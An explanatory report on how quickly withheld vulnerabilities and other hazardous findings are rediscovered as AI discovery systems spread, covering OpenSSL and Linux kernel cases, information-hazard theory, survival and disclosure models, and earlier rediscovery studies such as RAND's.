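# How long a dangerous discovery stays secret when rival AI systems can find it too

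## What is being decided when a dangerous finding is withheld?

People who search software for weaknesses or study dangerous microbes sometimes find something that would let a stranger do serious harm. They then have to decide whom to tell. Computer security, biology and nuclear research each have their own customs for this. AI models now do part of the searching, and several organisations use them to search the same material, so a finder who keeps quiet has to consider that someone else may find the same thing, perhaps within weeks.

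People at two companies reported the same flaw in OpenSSL, a free software library that much of the internet uses to encrypt its traffic, 63 days apart. The flaw could crash a program under narrow conditions. On 6 January 2026, Stanislav Fort and another researcher at the security company AISLE privately told OpenSSL's maintainers about it. In *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, Fort credits the find to an autonomous AI system that AISLE sells, and says the system also wrote the repair. On 10 March, Alex Gaynor of the AI company Anthropic reported the flaw too; Fort guesses that Gaynor used Mythos, an Anthropic model. OpenSSL (2026) gives both dates in its advisory of 7 April, which announced the repair, and rates the flaw Low in severity.

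Several finders reported a more serious flaw in quicker succession. A malicious server could use the flaw to crash a program that connected to it, and possibly to run code on the victim's machine. A University of Illinois researcher reported the flaw on 17 March, AISLE on 26 March and the chip maker Nvidia on 30 March, according to the advisory that OpenSSL (2026) issued with the repair on 9 June. Zero Day Initiative's *OpenSSL OCSP Stapling Verification Double Free Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) lists a further report on 16 April. OpenSSL did not record which of these finders used AI, so the case is better evidence of how many people were searching the same code than of what AI did.

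AISLE's product is a discovery system, meaning an AI model, with its tools and instructions, that searches for new findings with little human direction. Fort names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among those now searching OpenSSL's code. Rediscovery occurs when a second party finds a hazard without having learnt of it from the first.

### Publish, tell the defenders, or tell nobody

AISLE could have published its January finding, told nobody, or told only the defenders, meaning those who can reduce the harm. It chose the last option and told OpenSSL's maintainers. Defenders also include users who install fixes and, for a biological design, health authorities and the companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA.

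Withholding a finding can mean telling only defenders or telling nobody, and calling both "secrecy" causes confusion. An attacker with no other source learns equally little either way, but a private report lets defenders start repairs. AISLE's private report allowed repairs to start in January. If AISLE had kept silent, OpenSSL's first notice on record would have been Anthropic's report in March, and without Anthropic the flaw might have gone unrepaired for years. The complaint that secrecy leaves people exposed is therefore fair against telling nobody. It mostly doesn't apply to a private report with a repair under way, though users who don't know about the flaw still can't take precautions of their own.

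Software security has a settled routine called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher* describes a typical case. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, used an AI tool to find a flaw that had been in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, since 2017. It was a zero-day, a flaw that the maker has not yet fixed and may not know about. Lee told the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026, and over the next few days the team began work on a patch, or software fix, before the flaw was made public. The embargo is the agreed period during which the recipients of a report keep it to themselves.

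The three choices are a simplification. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, break a release down into what the finder releases, when, and to whom. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, ranks releases by level of detail, from the bare idea, through pseudocode and trained models, to a ready-made product. Readers need more skill to reproduce a result when less detail is published. A finder can therefore announce that a flaw exists without explaining how to exploit it. Whether that protects anyone depends on how much a capable reader can work out from the announcement.

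### Data, ideas and attention

The usual name for the general problem, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The term is broad enough to include spoilers. It refers to the risk, whereas "hazard" alone, as in the OpenSSL case, refers to the finding. Three of the types he lists matter here.

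A data hazard lies in specific content. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without the details. The idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and merely showing that something is possible can encourage others to try to repeat it. An attention hazard can arise even when the material is already public, because an adversary has to search through countless ways of doing harm to find a good one, and anyone who points to a promising area does part of that search for him. Bostrom adds that clumsy concealment often backfires, because an adversary who notices it will infer that there is something worth having.

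In software, working attack code would be a data hazard, and a remark that a certain component mishandles memory would be closer to an idea hazard. Discovery systems probably make the vaguer kinds of hazard worse, because someone who hears such a remark can have a system search that component instead of reading a great deal of code themselves. This is an inference, and no one has measured the effect in these cases. If it is right, a finder who wants to keep a discovery secret must withhold hints as well as details.

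### Would attackers have got it anyway?

Withholding a dangerous finding helps only against people who would otherwise have learnt of it sooner. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) built a framework for judging whether publishing a piece of research helps attackers more than defenders, and its first question is whether publication would bring anyone the knowledge sooner. They set aside every other benefit of open science, so their answer is one input to a decision about publishing. They were writing after a dispute over GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI declined to release in full in February 2019 for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University then replicated the model and published their version to show that holding it back was futile.

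The factor most relevant to this report is what they call counterfactual possession, meaning whether the attacker would have acquired the knowledge without the publication. This could happen in three ways: the attacker may discover it independently, given enough expertise and resources; attackers may share it among themselves, so that one discovery serves many; or another researcher may publish it. If any of these is likely to happen soon, publishing now gives attackers little that they would not soon have anyway.

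Shevlane and Dafoe list the third route, publication by a rival, but oddly tell researchers to leave it out of the decision. A researcher who expects a competitor to publish next month should ask what choice they would want "rolled out across the whole field". Otherwise each laboratory can excuse itself by pointing at the others, and they all publish, each proved right about the others only because everyone reasoned the same way. This seems sound as a rule for a field, but an estimate of how long a secret will last has to count the third route, because a finding that a rival publishes next month reaches attackers next month whatever anybody's principles. Whittlestone and Ovadya also acknowledge that another group may well release the thing anyway, but reply that delay can still make a substantial difference if it gives time to build defences.

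Shevlane and Dafoe's second factor is absorption, which covers whether attackers will read and understand the research, and how much more they need before they can act on it. Some publications contain everything an attack requires, while others are useless without heavy investment. Given both factors, the people who gain most from a publication are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the finding but not to have made it themselves. A first-rate state hacking team gains less because it might have found the flaw itself, and a complete novice gains less because they could do nothing with the report unless it came with working code.

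Discovery systems, which the 2020 paper does not cover, plausibly move both edges of that zone. An attacker with such a system may find flaws he could not have found before, so publication matters less to him. But the same kind of AI can also make publication more useful to a novice, by helping him apply a finding he would not have understood. The framework does not determine which effect is larger, which depends on who has the systems and how often different systems find the same things.

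For defenders, the framework starts with the matching question of whether they would have made the discovery themselves. The other questions are whether they can absorb the research, how many people will work on a solution once warned, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to spread.

Software flaws do well on most of these counts, and this is why Shevlane and Dafoe think they favour publication more than many other kinds of dangerous knowledge do. Programmers can often make a patch in a matter of weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users cheaply. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a flaw unaided, because the supply of flaws is constant and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Their other cases look much worse:

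- Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against (they cite HIV), so research on making a pathogen may help an attacker without giving anyone a defence.
- In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems, by hand, all over the world.
- Knowing how to enrich uranium in the 1960s would have helped a country to build a bomb and done almost nothing to help it survive one.

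Shevlane and Dafoe say the case for publishing software flaws holds "at least after the vendor has been given time to prepare a patch", a condition that people who borrow the argument tend to leave out. The argument supports telling the defenders first and the public second, and offers little support for publishing on the first day. The wait can last many weeks. OpenSSL released its two repairs thirteen and twelve weeks after the first reports.

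The time bought by withholding a finding is how much later a harmful actor gets it than if the finder published now. Preparation time is how long defenders need to make a countermeasure and put it in place. For the more serious OpenSSL flaw, preparation took at least the 84 days from the first report to the patch, and longer for anyone slow to install it. If the time bought is shorter than the preparation time, attackers can use the flaw before defenders are ready. If an attacker already has the finding when an honest researcher makes it, withholding buys no time against that attacker, and telling nobody only keeps defenders ignorant.

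### Who the second finder is

Secrecy did not fail in the OpenSSL cases, even though the first flaw was found again after 63 days and the second after nine. Each later finder also went privately to the people who could arrange a repair, and the flaw Anthropic reported was no more available to attackers the day after its report than the day before. Rediscovery does harm when the new finder misuses the finding, publishes it, or lets it leak. An honest rival who also withholds it leaves the protection in place, although one more organisation now holds the secret and might lose it.

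A flaw called Dirty Frag, also in the Linux kernel, shows the other outcome. Hyunwoo Kim reported it privately on 30 April 2026, according to The Record's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel hit by second major bug*, and on 7 May an unrelated third party published a way to exploit it, before any patch existed. Kim consulted the kernel's maintainers and, at their request, released his own write-up the same day. The embargo had been due to run until 12 May, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, which traced the breach to a developer called Trevor. He had noticed the weakness in a public code change, without using AI, and did not know that an embargo existed. "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into," he said. Because a public code change led him to the flaw, it is debatable whether this was rediscovery in the full sense. He meant no harm, but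 the protection ended five days early because the embargo bound only the people who had agreed to it.

The most important finders are those who never report what they found. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, an engineer at the Open Infrastructure Foundation, wrote on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) that he was tempted to give up on embargoes for any flaw found with a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, and to assume that others could easily find it too. Bachmeyer (2026) argued more firmly in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that maintainers should treat such flaws as already public, since a single attacker with a similar model is enough.

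The premise is right that one malicious finder can undo the work of any number of honest ones, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. Four honest reports within 30 days are good evidence that the OpenSSL flaw was easy to find for people who were examining that code closely. They are much weaker evidence of how many attackers were examining it too, or how well equipped those attackers were. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* relays one researcher's question: if ten honest people find the same flaw, how many others find it and stay quiet? An attacker who found the OpenSSL flaw that April would have had no reason to report it, so the advisory's list of finders would look the same whether no attackers had found it or several had.

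## How can the time bought be estimated?

A finder can estimate the chance that someone else will make the same discovery in a given month, and work out from that how long the secret will probably last. The calculation is short, but it is hard to choose the numbers to put into it.

### A constant chance of rediscovery

The simplest assumption is that the chance of rediscovery is the same every day, however long the secret has already lasted. Let L be the total rediscovery rate per year across everyone who might find the hazard. The chance that someone finds it on a given day is about L/365, so the chance that the secret survives a year is about (1 − L/365)^365. If we divide the year into shorter and shorter steps instead of days, this probability approaches exp(−L). The probability of surviving t years is then exp(−Lt), where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

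The mean wait is 1/L. The median wait, after which half of such discoveries are no longer secret, is ln 2/L, or about 0.69/L. It is shorter than the mean because a few very long-lived secrets raise the mean.

Suppose a withheld software flaw has a 5.7% chance of being rediscovered within a year, an estimate from when people did the searching. Solving exp(−L) = 0.943 gives a constant rediscovery rate of L = 0.0587 per year. The median wait until rediscovery is then 11.8 years and the mean is 17 years. The chance that nobody rediscovers the flaw during a 90-day embargo is about 98.6%.

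Each additional rival raises L, the total rate at which rivals make the discovery. If three groups search independently, with rates of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 a year, L is 0.10 and the mean wait for the first rediscovery is ten years. But L includes honest finders, and the time bought ends only when somebody misuses the finding or makes it public. If a share m of finders would do either, the rate of misuse or disclosure is mL, and the chance that neither has happened by time t is exp(−mLt). With L at 0.0587 a year and m at 0.1, the mean wait for misuse or disclosure is 170 years.

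Hardly anyone knows m, and the answer depends on it as strongly as on L. m also changes when L changes. For example, adding an honest, discreet rival raises L and lowers m in proportion, so mL stays the same.

An attacker may also have the finding already. If the chance of that is q, the chance that no attacker has it at time t drops to (1 − q) exp(−mLt). The Linux flaw that Taeyang Lee reported in 2026 had been in the kernel for nine years. If dangerous finders had appeared at a rate of 0.0587 a year throughout, the chance that one had found it before him was 41%. At a tenth of that rate, it was 5%. These figures probably overstate the danger somewhat, because they assume that people searched as hard in 2017 as in 2026.

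### Well-meaning holders who publish

The dangerous share m includes people who mean no harm. A finder who believes that publication will do more good than harm may publish, and one such person is enough to end the secrecy. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse this situation in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If n people hold a finding and each independently publishes with probability p, the chance that all of them keep quiet is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With ten holders and a 5% chance for each, the chance of publication is about 40%.

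In the model, no holder is selfish or biased. Each holder estimates the value of publishing with a random error, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1, a clear mistake, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single holder publishes about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one holder publishes is about 50% with four holders and 58% with five, because the most optimistic member decides even though the group's average opinion may be sound.

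This formula is consistent with the survival model. If holders turn up over time at rate L and each publishes with probability p, the chance that the finding is still unpublished at time t is exp(−pLt), the same as if publishers were a share p of all finders. The version with a fixed n is more useful when the number of holders is known, for instance when a maintainer shares a report under embargo with twenty companies, which all hold the secret from the first day.

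The model's weak assumption is independence. Twenty companies on one mailing list hear each other's reasons, and an agreement binds them, so their decisions will not be independent. People who rediscover a flaw on their own fit the model much better. For example, Hyunwoo Kim's embargo on Dirty Frag failed because of someone who had never heard of the embargo.

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each holder should be more reluctant to act the more holders there are. In their example, the value of the action varies as widely as the errors in estimating it. A lone holder should act on any estimate above zero, but each of two holders should require an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and each of four should require at least one standard deviation. Holders can follow the rule without talking to each other, which is useful when talking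 may itself spread the hazard. But they need some idea of how many holders there are, and a finder whose rivals run discovery systems in private has little evidence of that.

A holder's decision can also change over time. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He assumed, rightly, that others were doing similar experiments, and decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was building a bomb and confided in colleagues, which, according to Bostrom and colleagues, set off the British bomb project. So p can jump when circumstances change, and it can do so for many holders at once.

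*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their principle. That is a fair objection to a general rule against acting alone, since some who did so may have been right. But publication still becomes more likely as more parties hold the discovery, whether or not it is wise.

### When the searching speeds up

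A constant L makes little sense if discovery systems get better or more numerous every month. Suppose instead that the rate starts at L and grows exponentially, so that at time t it is L exp(gt). The chance of survival depends on the total rate accumulated up to t, which is (L/g)(exp(gt) − 1). Half of the secrets have gone when that total reaches ln 2, and solving for t gives the median wait:

(1/g) ln(1 + g ln 2 / L)

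If the rate doubles every four months, g is 2.08 a year. Starting from the same 5.7%, the median wait falls from 11.8 years to 1.6. It would be 3.2 years if the rate doubled every year, and 4.7 if it doubled every two years. The four-month figure is an illustration rather than a measurement of how fast rediscovery is growing.

The effect is very uneven over time, as the chance of rediscovery by different dates shows:

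| Time since the discovery | Constant 5.7% a year | Same start, doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 1 year | 5.7% | 18% |
| 2 years | 11% | 83% |

Growth in the rate of rediscovery has little effect on a 90-day embargo that begins when the rate is low, but it ruins a plan to keep something secret for years. It therefore threatens a government that stockpiles software flaws, or a laboratory that hopes nobody will think of a certain experiment this decade, far more than a researcher waiting for a patch. Growth becomes a problem for the researcher later, when the rate is already high at the start of each new embargo.

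Fast growth also makes the starting rate matter less. With no growth, a tenfold error in L means a tenfold error in the median. With a four-month doubling, a starting rate ten times higher lowers the median from 1.6 years to 0.6, and one ten times lower raises it only to 2.6. The same goes for m, because the formula multiplies m by L. With that doubling time, the 170 years given above for a world where one finder in ten is dangerous falls to a median of 2.6 years, so rare attackers mean a long delay only if growth is also slow.

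All this assumes that the rediscovery rate is proportional to search effort. The best evidence on that assumption comes from an older kind of automated search.

### More machines find the same flaws faster

A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of semi-random inputs and waits for a crash. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied how the results scale with computing power, using two popular fuzzers, nearly 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time. They concluded that twice as many machines find the same flaws in half the time, but that each doubling of the number of machines adds only roughly as many new flaws as the doubling before it.

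Böhme and Falk's evidence is stronger for the result on new flaws than for the result on known ones. They report, for instance, that 512 machines would cut the time to expose a set of known flaws from five hours and forty minutes to under a minute. They calculated this by recording ordinary runs and dividing the times by 512, which assumes that machines share what they learn instantly and without overhead. Given that assumption, it almost follows that doubling the machines halves the time. The finding that new flaws require far more machines reflects how the programs behave. On a test suite of 25 programs with known flaws, a straight line fitted to the number of extra flaws against the number of doublings in machines explained at least 97% of the variation.

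Böhme and Falk explain this by saying that flaws differ enormously in how easy they are to trigger. If a random input triggers a given flaw with probability p, the chance of having found it after n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same expression as in the unilateralist's curse with inputs in place of people. While that chance is small, doubling n roughly doubles it. But if each flaw is about half as likely to be triggered as the one before it, doubling n finds only about one more flaw. Their simulations reproduced the pattern in the data when they assumed a spread of difficulties like this, but not when they assumed a single flaw.

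A rival with the same tool and far more machines will quickly find what the first searcher found, but little that the first searcher missed. Böhme and Falk imagine Google running a hundred times its usual 25,000 machines on its own software, then finding and fixing five serious flaws. An attacker would need a hundred times more machines than that, or 250 million, to find about five others. Google is protected because it fixed the flaws it found. If it had only kept them secret, an attacker with as many machines as Google would have a good chance of finding them.

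For one flaw and one tool, it seems reasonable to assume that the rate rises in proportion to effort. The assumption is less certain when the effort is spread over many rivals. In a side experiment by Böhme and Falk, 32 fuzzers that did not share their results covered new code hardly faster than 32 of a simpler type that learns nothing from its results. Rival organisations do not share either, so ten small ones may add less to L than a single organisation with as many machines as all ten combined. *UltraFuzz* (2020), by contrast, reports that fuzzers with well-organised sharing sped up more than in proportion to the number of machines, even after counting the overhead of coordination.

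A change of tool is harder to allow for, as practitioners pointed out on Twitter in reply to Böhme and Falk. Cornelius Aschermann observed that the difficulty of finding a flaw is not fixed, because better methods of generating inputs and better feedback can cut the effort required by orders of magnitude. Most progress in AI-driven searching presumably comes from new models that can analyse code the old ones could not, rather than from running the old ones on more machines. A flaw that was practically out of reach can become easy to find as soon as a better model comes out. Real rediscovery rates may therefore rise in steps, in which case the growth model's smooth curve would be too gentle at some dates and too steep at others.

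AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that each new model makes some hidden flaws findable and exposes a layer of harder ones behind them, so searching never finishes. AISLE sells discovery and has an interest in saying that it will stay scarce, but the claim is compatible with Böhme and Falk's results. A supply of harder flaws would not protect an existing secret, though, because a new model can make that particular flaw easy for others to find.

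### Easy secrets go first

When flaws differ in difficulty, using a single L for all of them gives wrong answers. Suppose a tenth of the secrets are easy to find, with a rediscovery rate of 2 a year, and the rest are hard, with a rate of 0.02. The average rate is 0.218, and putting it into the survival formula predicts that 34% of the secrets will last five years. But 81% do, because nearly all the easy ones are rediscovered in the first two years and few of the hard ones are. After one year, the average rate among the remaining secrets has already dropped to 0.05.

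The estimate therefore depends on the age of the secrets used to make it. A rediscovery rate taken from old, surviving secrets is too low for a fresh one, because the secrets that are easy to find have already dropped out of the sample, while a rate taken from the first weeks after discovery is too high for a secret that has already lasted for years. The mean wait is also a poor guide. It is 45 years for this invented collection as a whole, but six months for the tenth of secrets that are easy to find.

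A finder usually knows something about whether his secret is easy or hard to find. It is probably easy if a cheap run of a widely sold system turned it up in an afternoon, and probably harder if it took a specialist a year and an unusual idea, though a better model might make it easier. The record of how he found it is probably a better guide to L than any published average.

### Systems that resemble each other

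Adding up the rates of separate rivals assumes that they search independently. Ten companies that rent the same AI model and point it at the same code with similar instructions are not independent. If each system has a 10% chance of finding a typical flaw within a month, and the systems succeed independently, the chance that at least one of the ten finds it is about 65%. If they always succeed or fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as for one system.

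The lower figure of 10% is not reassuring for someone deciding whether to withhold a flaw, because it applies to a flaw about which nothing is yet known. That person has already found the flaw, perhaps with the same system that the rivals use. If the systems succeed and fail together, this is strong evidence that the rivals' systems will succeed too, and the chance that they find the flaw within the month is close to 100%. The chance stays at 65% if the systems are unrelated, since one system's success is then no evidence about the others.

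When systems are similar, many flaws go unfound, but a flaw that one system finds is much more likely to be found by the others. Real systems fall between the two extremes, so their overlap should be measured rather than assumed. Until a finder has measured it for its own system, it should probably treat a rival with the same model as a much bigger threat than an equally active rival with a different one. Estimates that assume systems find flaws independently will tend to overstate the time bought against a rival with the same model.

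### Days of exposure

A finder who knows roughly how long a secret will last still has to decide whether to keep it. Publication reveals the flaw to attackers immediately, but it may also lead to a faster fix, because the maintainers drop other work and outsiders help. For example, if a private report led to a fix in 90 days and publication led to one in 30, publication would leave attackers knowing about the flaw for 30 days before anyone had a patch.

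With a private report, exposure begins only if and when a dangerous finder turns up, and it lasts for what is left of the 90 days. If the mean wait for such a finder is T days, so that T is 1/(mL) converted into days, the average exposure is

90 − T(1 − exp(−90/T))

This gives about 61 exposed days when T is 30 days, about 10 when T is a year, and well under one when T is 17 years, the mean wait in the first example. The two policies break even at a T of about 103 days. The finder should publish if dangerous finders turn up faster than that, and report privately otherwise.

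The comparison treats every exposed day as equally harmful, which may be wrong. After publication anyone can attack, whereas a lone rediscoverer has limited time and targets and may hold back to avoid revealing the flaw. If a day of exposure to the rediscoverer does half the harm of a day after publication, the break-even rediscovery time falls to about 32 days. If it does a third or less, private reporting is the better choice however fast rediscovery is, because even 90 days of such exposure would do no more harm than 30 days after publication. But a lone rediscoverer could also do more harm per day, for example if it is a skilled state agency whose victims have had no warning and cannot protect themselves. If each such day does 1.5 times the harm of a day after publication, the break-even rises to about 171 days.

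If every finder is dangerous, the threshold is a mean wait of 103 days, which requires a rediscovery rate about 60 times higher than 5.7% a year. If the rate doubles every four months, it would reach that level in about two years, after six doublings. If only one finder in ten is dangerous, it would take about three years. Both the calculations and their inputs are illustrative, but the general pattern should hold with better numbers. A private report has a huge advantage when rediscovery is slow, but that advantage can disappear within a few years if the rate keeps doubling.

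The calculation covers only private reporting, because no patch is due on day 90 if the finder tells nobody. It also leaves out what happens after the patch is released. *Network Security*, an economics discussion paper, points out that an update protects only the customers who install it, while the disclosure helps hackers work out the flaw by reverse engineering. Private reporting also ends in a public patch, so this harm arises under either policy and mostly cancels out in the comparison.

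### Models in which people respond

The exposure comparison takes the 90 days and the 30 days as given. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) treats the length of the embargo as a choice. In its model, a social planner, such as the American coordination centre CERT/CC, decides how long to protect the software's maker from disclosure. The maker responds to that decision, so the policy affects both how fast the patch arrives and how good it is.

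If a firm deadline got the private fix done in 60 days instead of 90, with everything else in the invented case unchanged, the break-even would fall from 103 days to about 38. Private reporting would then remain the better choice even if rediscovery were much faster. Here, pressure on slow makers keeps secrecy towards attackers worthwhile, although the two are usually presented as opposites. A patch rushed out in 60 days that didn't work would lose this gain, so patch quality belongs in the model.

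Attackers respond as well. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models software makers, a hacker and users who decide whether an update is worth installing. In this model, disclosing flaws through updates can be the best policy only when searching for a zero-day costs the hacker little. This agrees with the exposure comparison, in which a short T favours publication. Cheap discovery systems lower the hacker's cost, so under both models the case for openness grows stronger as these systems spread. Neither model gives the point at which disclosure becomes the better choice for a real piece of software.

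The effort of honest searchers also affects whether they find a flaw before attackers do. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) builds on an earlier model by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang in which paid researchers and attackers race to find the same serious flaws. Each searcher's chance of finding a flaw first depends on their effort relative to their rivals' effort. If everyone works equally hard, the chance is one divided by the number of searchers. The first find ends the race, because a report leads to a fix and the model assumes that the maker also notices and repairs any flaw an attacker exploits.

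Oyama and colleagues' model includes the rules that companies have introduced against floods of worthless AI-written reports, such as deposits and compulsory demonstrations. These rules burden honest researchers but not attackers. In their basic calculation, a rise in this burden shrinks the pool of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. Attackers then win more of the races, but the maker spends less on reading reports and is better off overall if reading them is expensive enough. In the survival model this is a rise in m, because there are fewer honest finders and the same number of dangerous ones. Attackers would not find a secret flaw any sooner, but they could exploit it for longer. The assumption that exploited flaws get noticed and repaired is optimistic, since a careful spy may use one for years.

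States that want to attack as well as defend must also choose whether to stockpile a flaw or report it to the software's maker. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) models this choice for two rival countries that use the same software, whose maker repairs any reported flaw for everyone. A country gains 1 if it holds a flaw that its rival lacks and loses 1 if only the rival holds one. Each country also loses between 0 and 1 for leaving its own public exposed to criminals. A country that finds a flaw never knows whether its rival already has it.

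If its rival is sure to hand over the flaws it finds, a country does better by stockpiling its own whenever the social cost is below the maximum of 1. Both countries handing over their flaws is therefore not a stable outcome. When the two are equally skilled, both stockpile as long as the social cost is below a third. Above that, one of them hands its flaws over to be fixed. When their skills differ, the weaker country is the first to switch as the social cost rises. If the stronger country has a 70% chance of finding a flaw first, then against a stockpiling rival the weaker prefers to hand flaws over once the social cost passes about 0.18, while the stronger prefers to stockpile up to about 0.54.

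The model does not represent time. It assumes that a flaw is repaired as soon as its finder hands it over, which Moore and colleagues admit is unrealistic, and that the rival either rediscovers a stockpiled flaw or does not. For equally matched countries, the chance of rediscovery is one half. That is far higher than a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year would produce within the usual length of an embargo, but closer to what similar discovery systems might produce. Moore and colleagues found that countries are least likely to hand over flaws when their technical abilities are similar. If AI gives weaker states the searching power of stronger ones, their model implies that fewer flaws would reach the people who can fix them, even though rivals would find the same flaws more often.

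## How long did secrets last when people did the searching?

Most measurements of rediscovery cover the years 2002 to 2017, before AI models could find serious flaws on their own. They are now useful mainly as a baseline for judging how unusual the duplicate reports of 2026 are. Even for that period, the estimates differ widely. One study estimated a less than 1% chance that someone else would find and publish a secret flaw within 90 days. Another, from the same year, estimated about a 20% chance of a second report within 90 days for flaws in Google's Android system.

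### A seller's private stockpile

The low figure comes from Ablon and Bogart (2017), *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A company that finds zero-days and turns them into exploits, meaning working attack code, gave them rare access to 207 of its exploits from 2002 to 2016. The report calls the company BUSBY to protect its identity. Many of BUSBY's products went to nation-states. BUSBY left out another 20 to 30 exploits because they were operationally sensitive.

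Three analysts went through BUSBY's code and notes to determine when BUSBY had found each flaw. They spent 30 to 45 minutes per flaw searching the web, mailing lists and public databases for any sign that an outsider had published it. A published flaw counted as dead even if the person who posted it thought it was an ordinary bug.

Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so averaging the lifetimes of only those that had stopped being secret would have given too low an answer. Ablon and Bogart instead used the Kaplan-Meier estimate, a method from medical statistics. For each age at which a flaw stopped being secret, the method takes the share of flaws still under observation that stayed secret past that age, then multiplies these shares together. A flaw that was three years old and still secret when the study ended counts as secret up to three years and then drops out of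 the calculation.

For the 127 exploits with good enough records, the median life was 5.07 years. A quarter lasted less than 1.51 years, and a quarter lasted more than 9.53. Calculating the mean required an assumption about the part of the survival curve that could not be observed. A constant death rate, which fitted the data well, gave a mean of 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8.

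The report's other famous number is that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile within a year, which is hard to reconcile with its estimated mean life of 6.9 years. At a constant rate, that mean life implies that 13.5% of secrets die in the first year, while 5.7% a year would imply a mean life of 17 years. The difference probably comes from how RAND calculated the 5.7%. It is the median of one-year rates that varied a great deal (the standard deviation was 6.8 percentage points), so a few bad years would raise the average without moving the median. The stockpile also included exploits of uncertain status and flaws that had disappeared when the maker rewrote the code, whereas the survival estimate used only flaws that were clearly alive or dead. The 90-day figure of 0.87% is also a median, and the survival estimate would put it at about 3.5%. RAND's own evidence therefore suggests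 that 5.7% is a low estimate of the yearly rediscovery rate.

Over the full 14 years, about 40% of the exploits became public. BUSBY itself disclosed eight of these, sometimes because it thought someone else was about to find them and sometimes for teaching or marketing. Outsiders made the rest public, about 36% of all the exploits.

Ablon and Bogart also looked for features that would predict how long an exploit would last, such as the type of flaw, the operating system, or whether the source code was public. They found none that was statistically significant, though 127 exploits is a small sample for this purpose. Exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders may be an exception. Seven of the nine died, after an average of only 1.4 years. A flaw that is for sale may have more than one buyer, or its discoverer may have told others about it, but seven cases are too few to be sure.

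### The wrong rivals

A government that keeps a flaw secret wants to know whether its adversaries have found it too. RAND had no adversary's stockpile to compare with BUSBY's, so it used publicly known flaws instead. It had to assume that other private groups find flaws in a somewhat similar way, which its report calls "a weak assumption".

Hanno Böck, a German journalist, thought that understated the problem. On his blog, hboeck, he objected that RAND had replaced a question it couldn't answer with a different one, and that people who read only the summary or press release would not learn of this. He also pointed out that nobody else can check the data, and that BUSBY has an interest in the outcome, a conflict the report never discusses. Jason Healey of Columbia University told The Intercept something similar about the comparison. People who look for flaws to collect a reward from the maker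 want different things from people who look for flaws to use in attacks, so the relevant overlap is between one seller's stock of flaws and another's.

Böck called the conclusions "almost entirely meaningless", which seems too strong. Public discoveries are a subset of all discoveries, so the public rate is a lower bound on the total rate at which others found BUSBY's flaws. RAND also presents it as a lower bound, but people quote it as an estimate, and nobody knows how much higher the true rate is.

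### Duplicate reports to software makers

The other way to measure rediscovery is to count how often two people report the same flaw in the makers' records. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, did this early on, in reply to the security researcher Eric Rescorla. Rescorla argued that a product contains so many flaws that an attacker is unlikely to find the same one as an honest researcher. If so, honest researchers do harm even when they report privately, because attackers learn from the eventual patch about a flaw they would probably never have found, and many users install patches late or not at all.

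The argument depends almost entirely on the rediscovery rate being negligible, and Ozment found that it wasn't. He counted how often Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 credited more than one finder. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives his result as "just under 8%" on one page and 6.84% on another. Both figures are rough, because people credited together may have worked together, and Microsoft stops adding credits once a patch is out, so later finders aren't counted.

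Herr and colleagues applied the same idea to much larger records: the bug databases of the browsers Chrome and Firefox, Google's records for Android, and the credits in OpenSSL's advisories. They published their paper in July 2017 and a corrected edition within months. People still quote the first edition, although the corrections matter, especially for Chrome.

| | July 2017 edition | October 2017 edition |
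|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the dataset | more than 4,300 | 2,679 |
| Chrome | 12.57% within 60 days | 9.5% at three months, 10.8% in all |
| Android | 13.9% within 60 days, 20% within 90 | 13.9% at one month, 20.2% at three, 21.9% in all |
| Firefox | 17.1% in all | 14.0% in all |
| All products together | 15% to 20% within a year | 12.7% |
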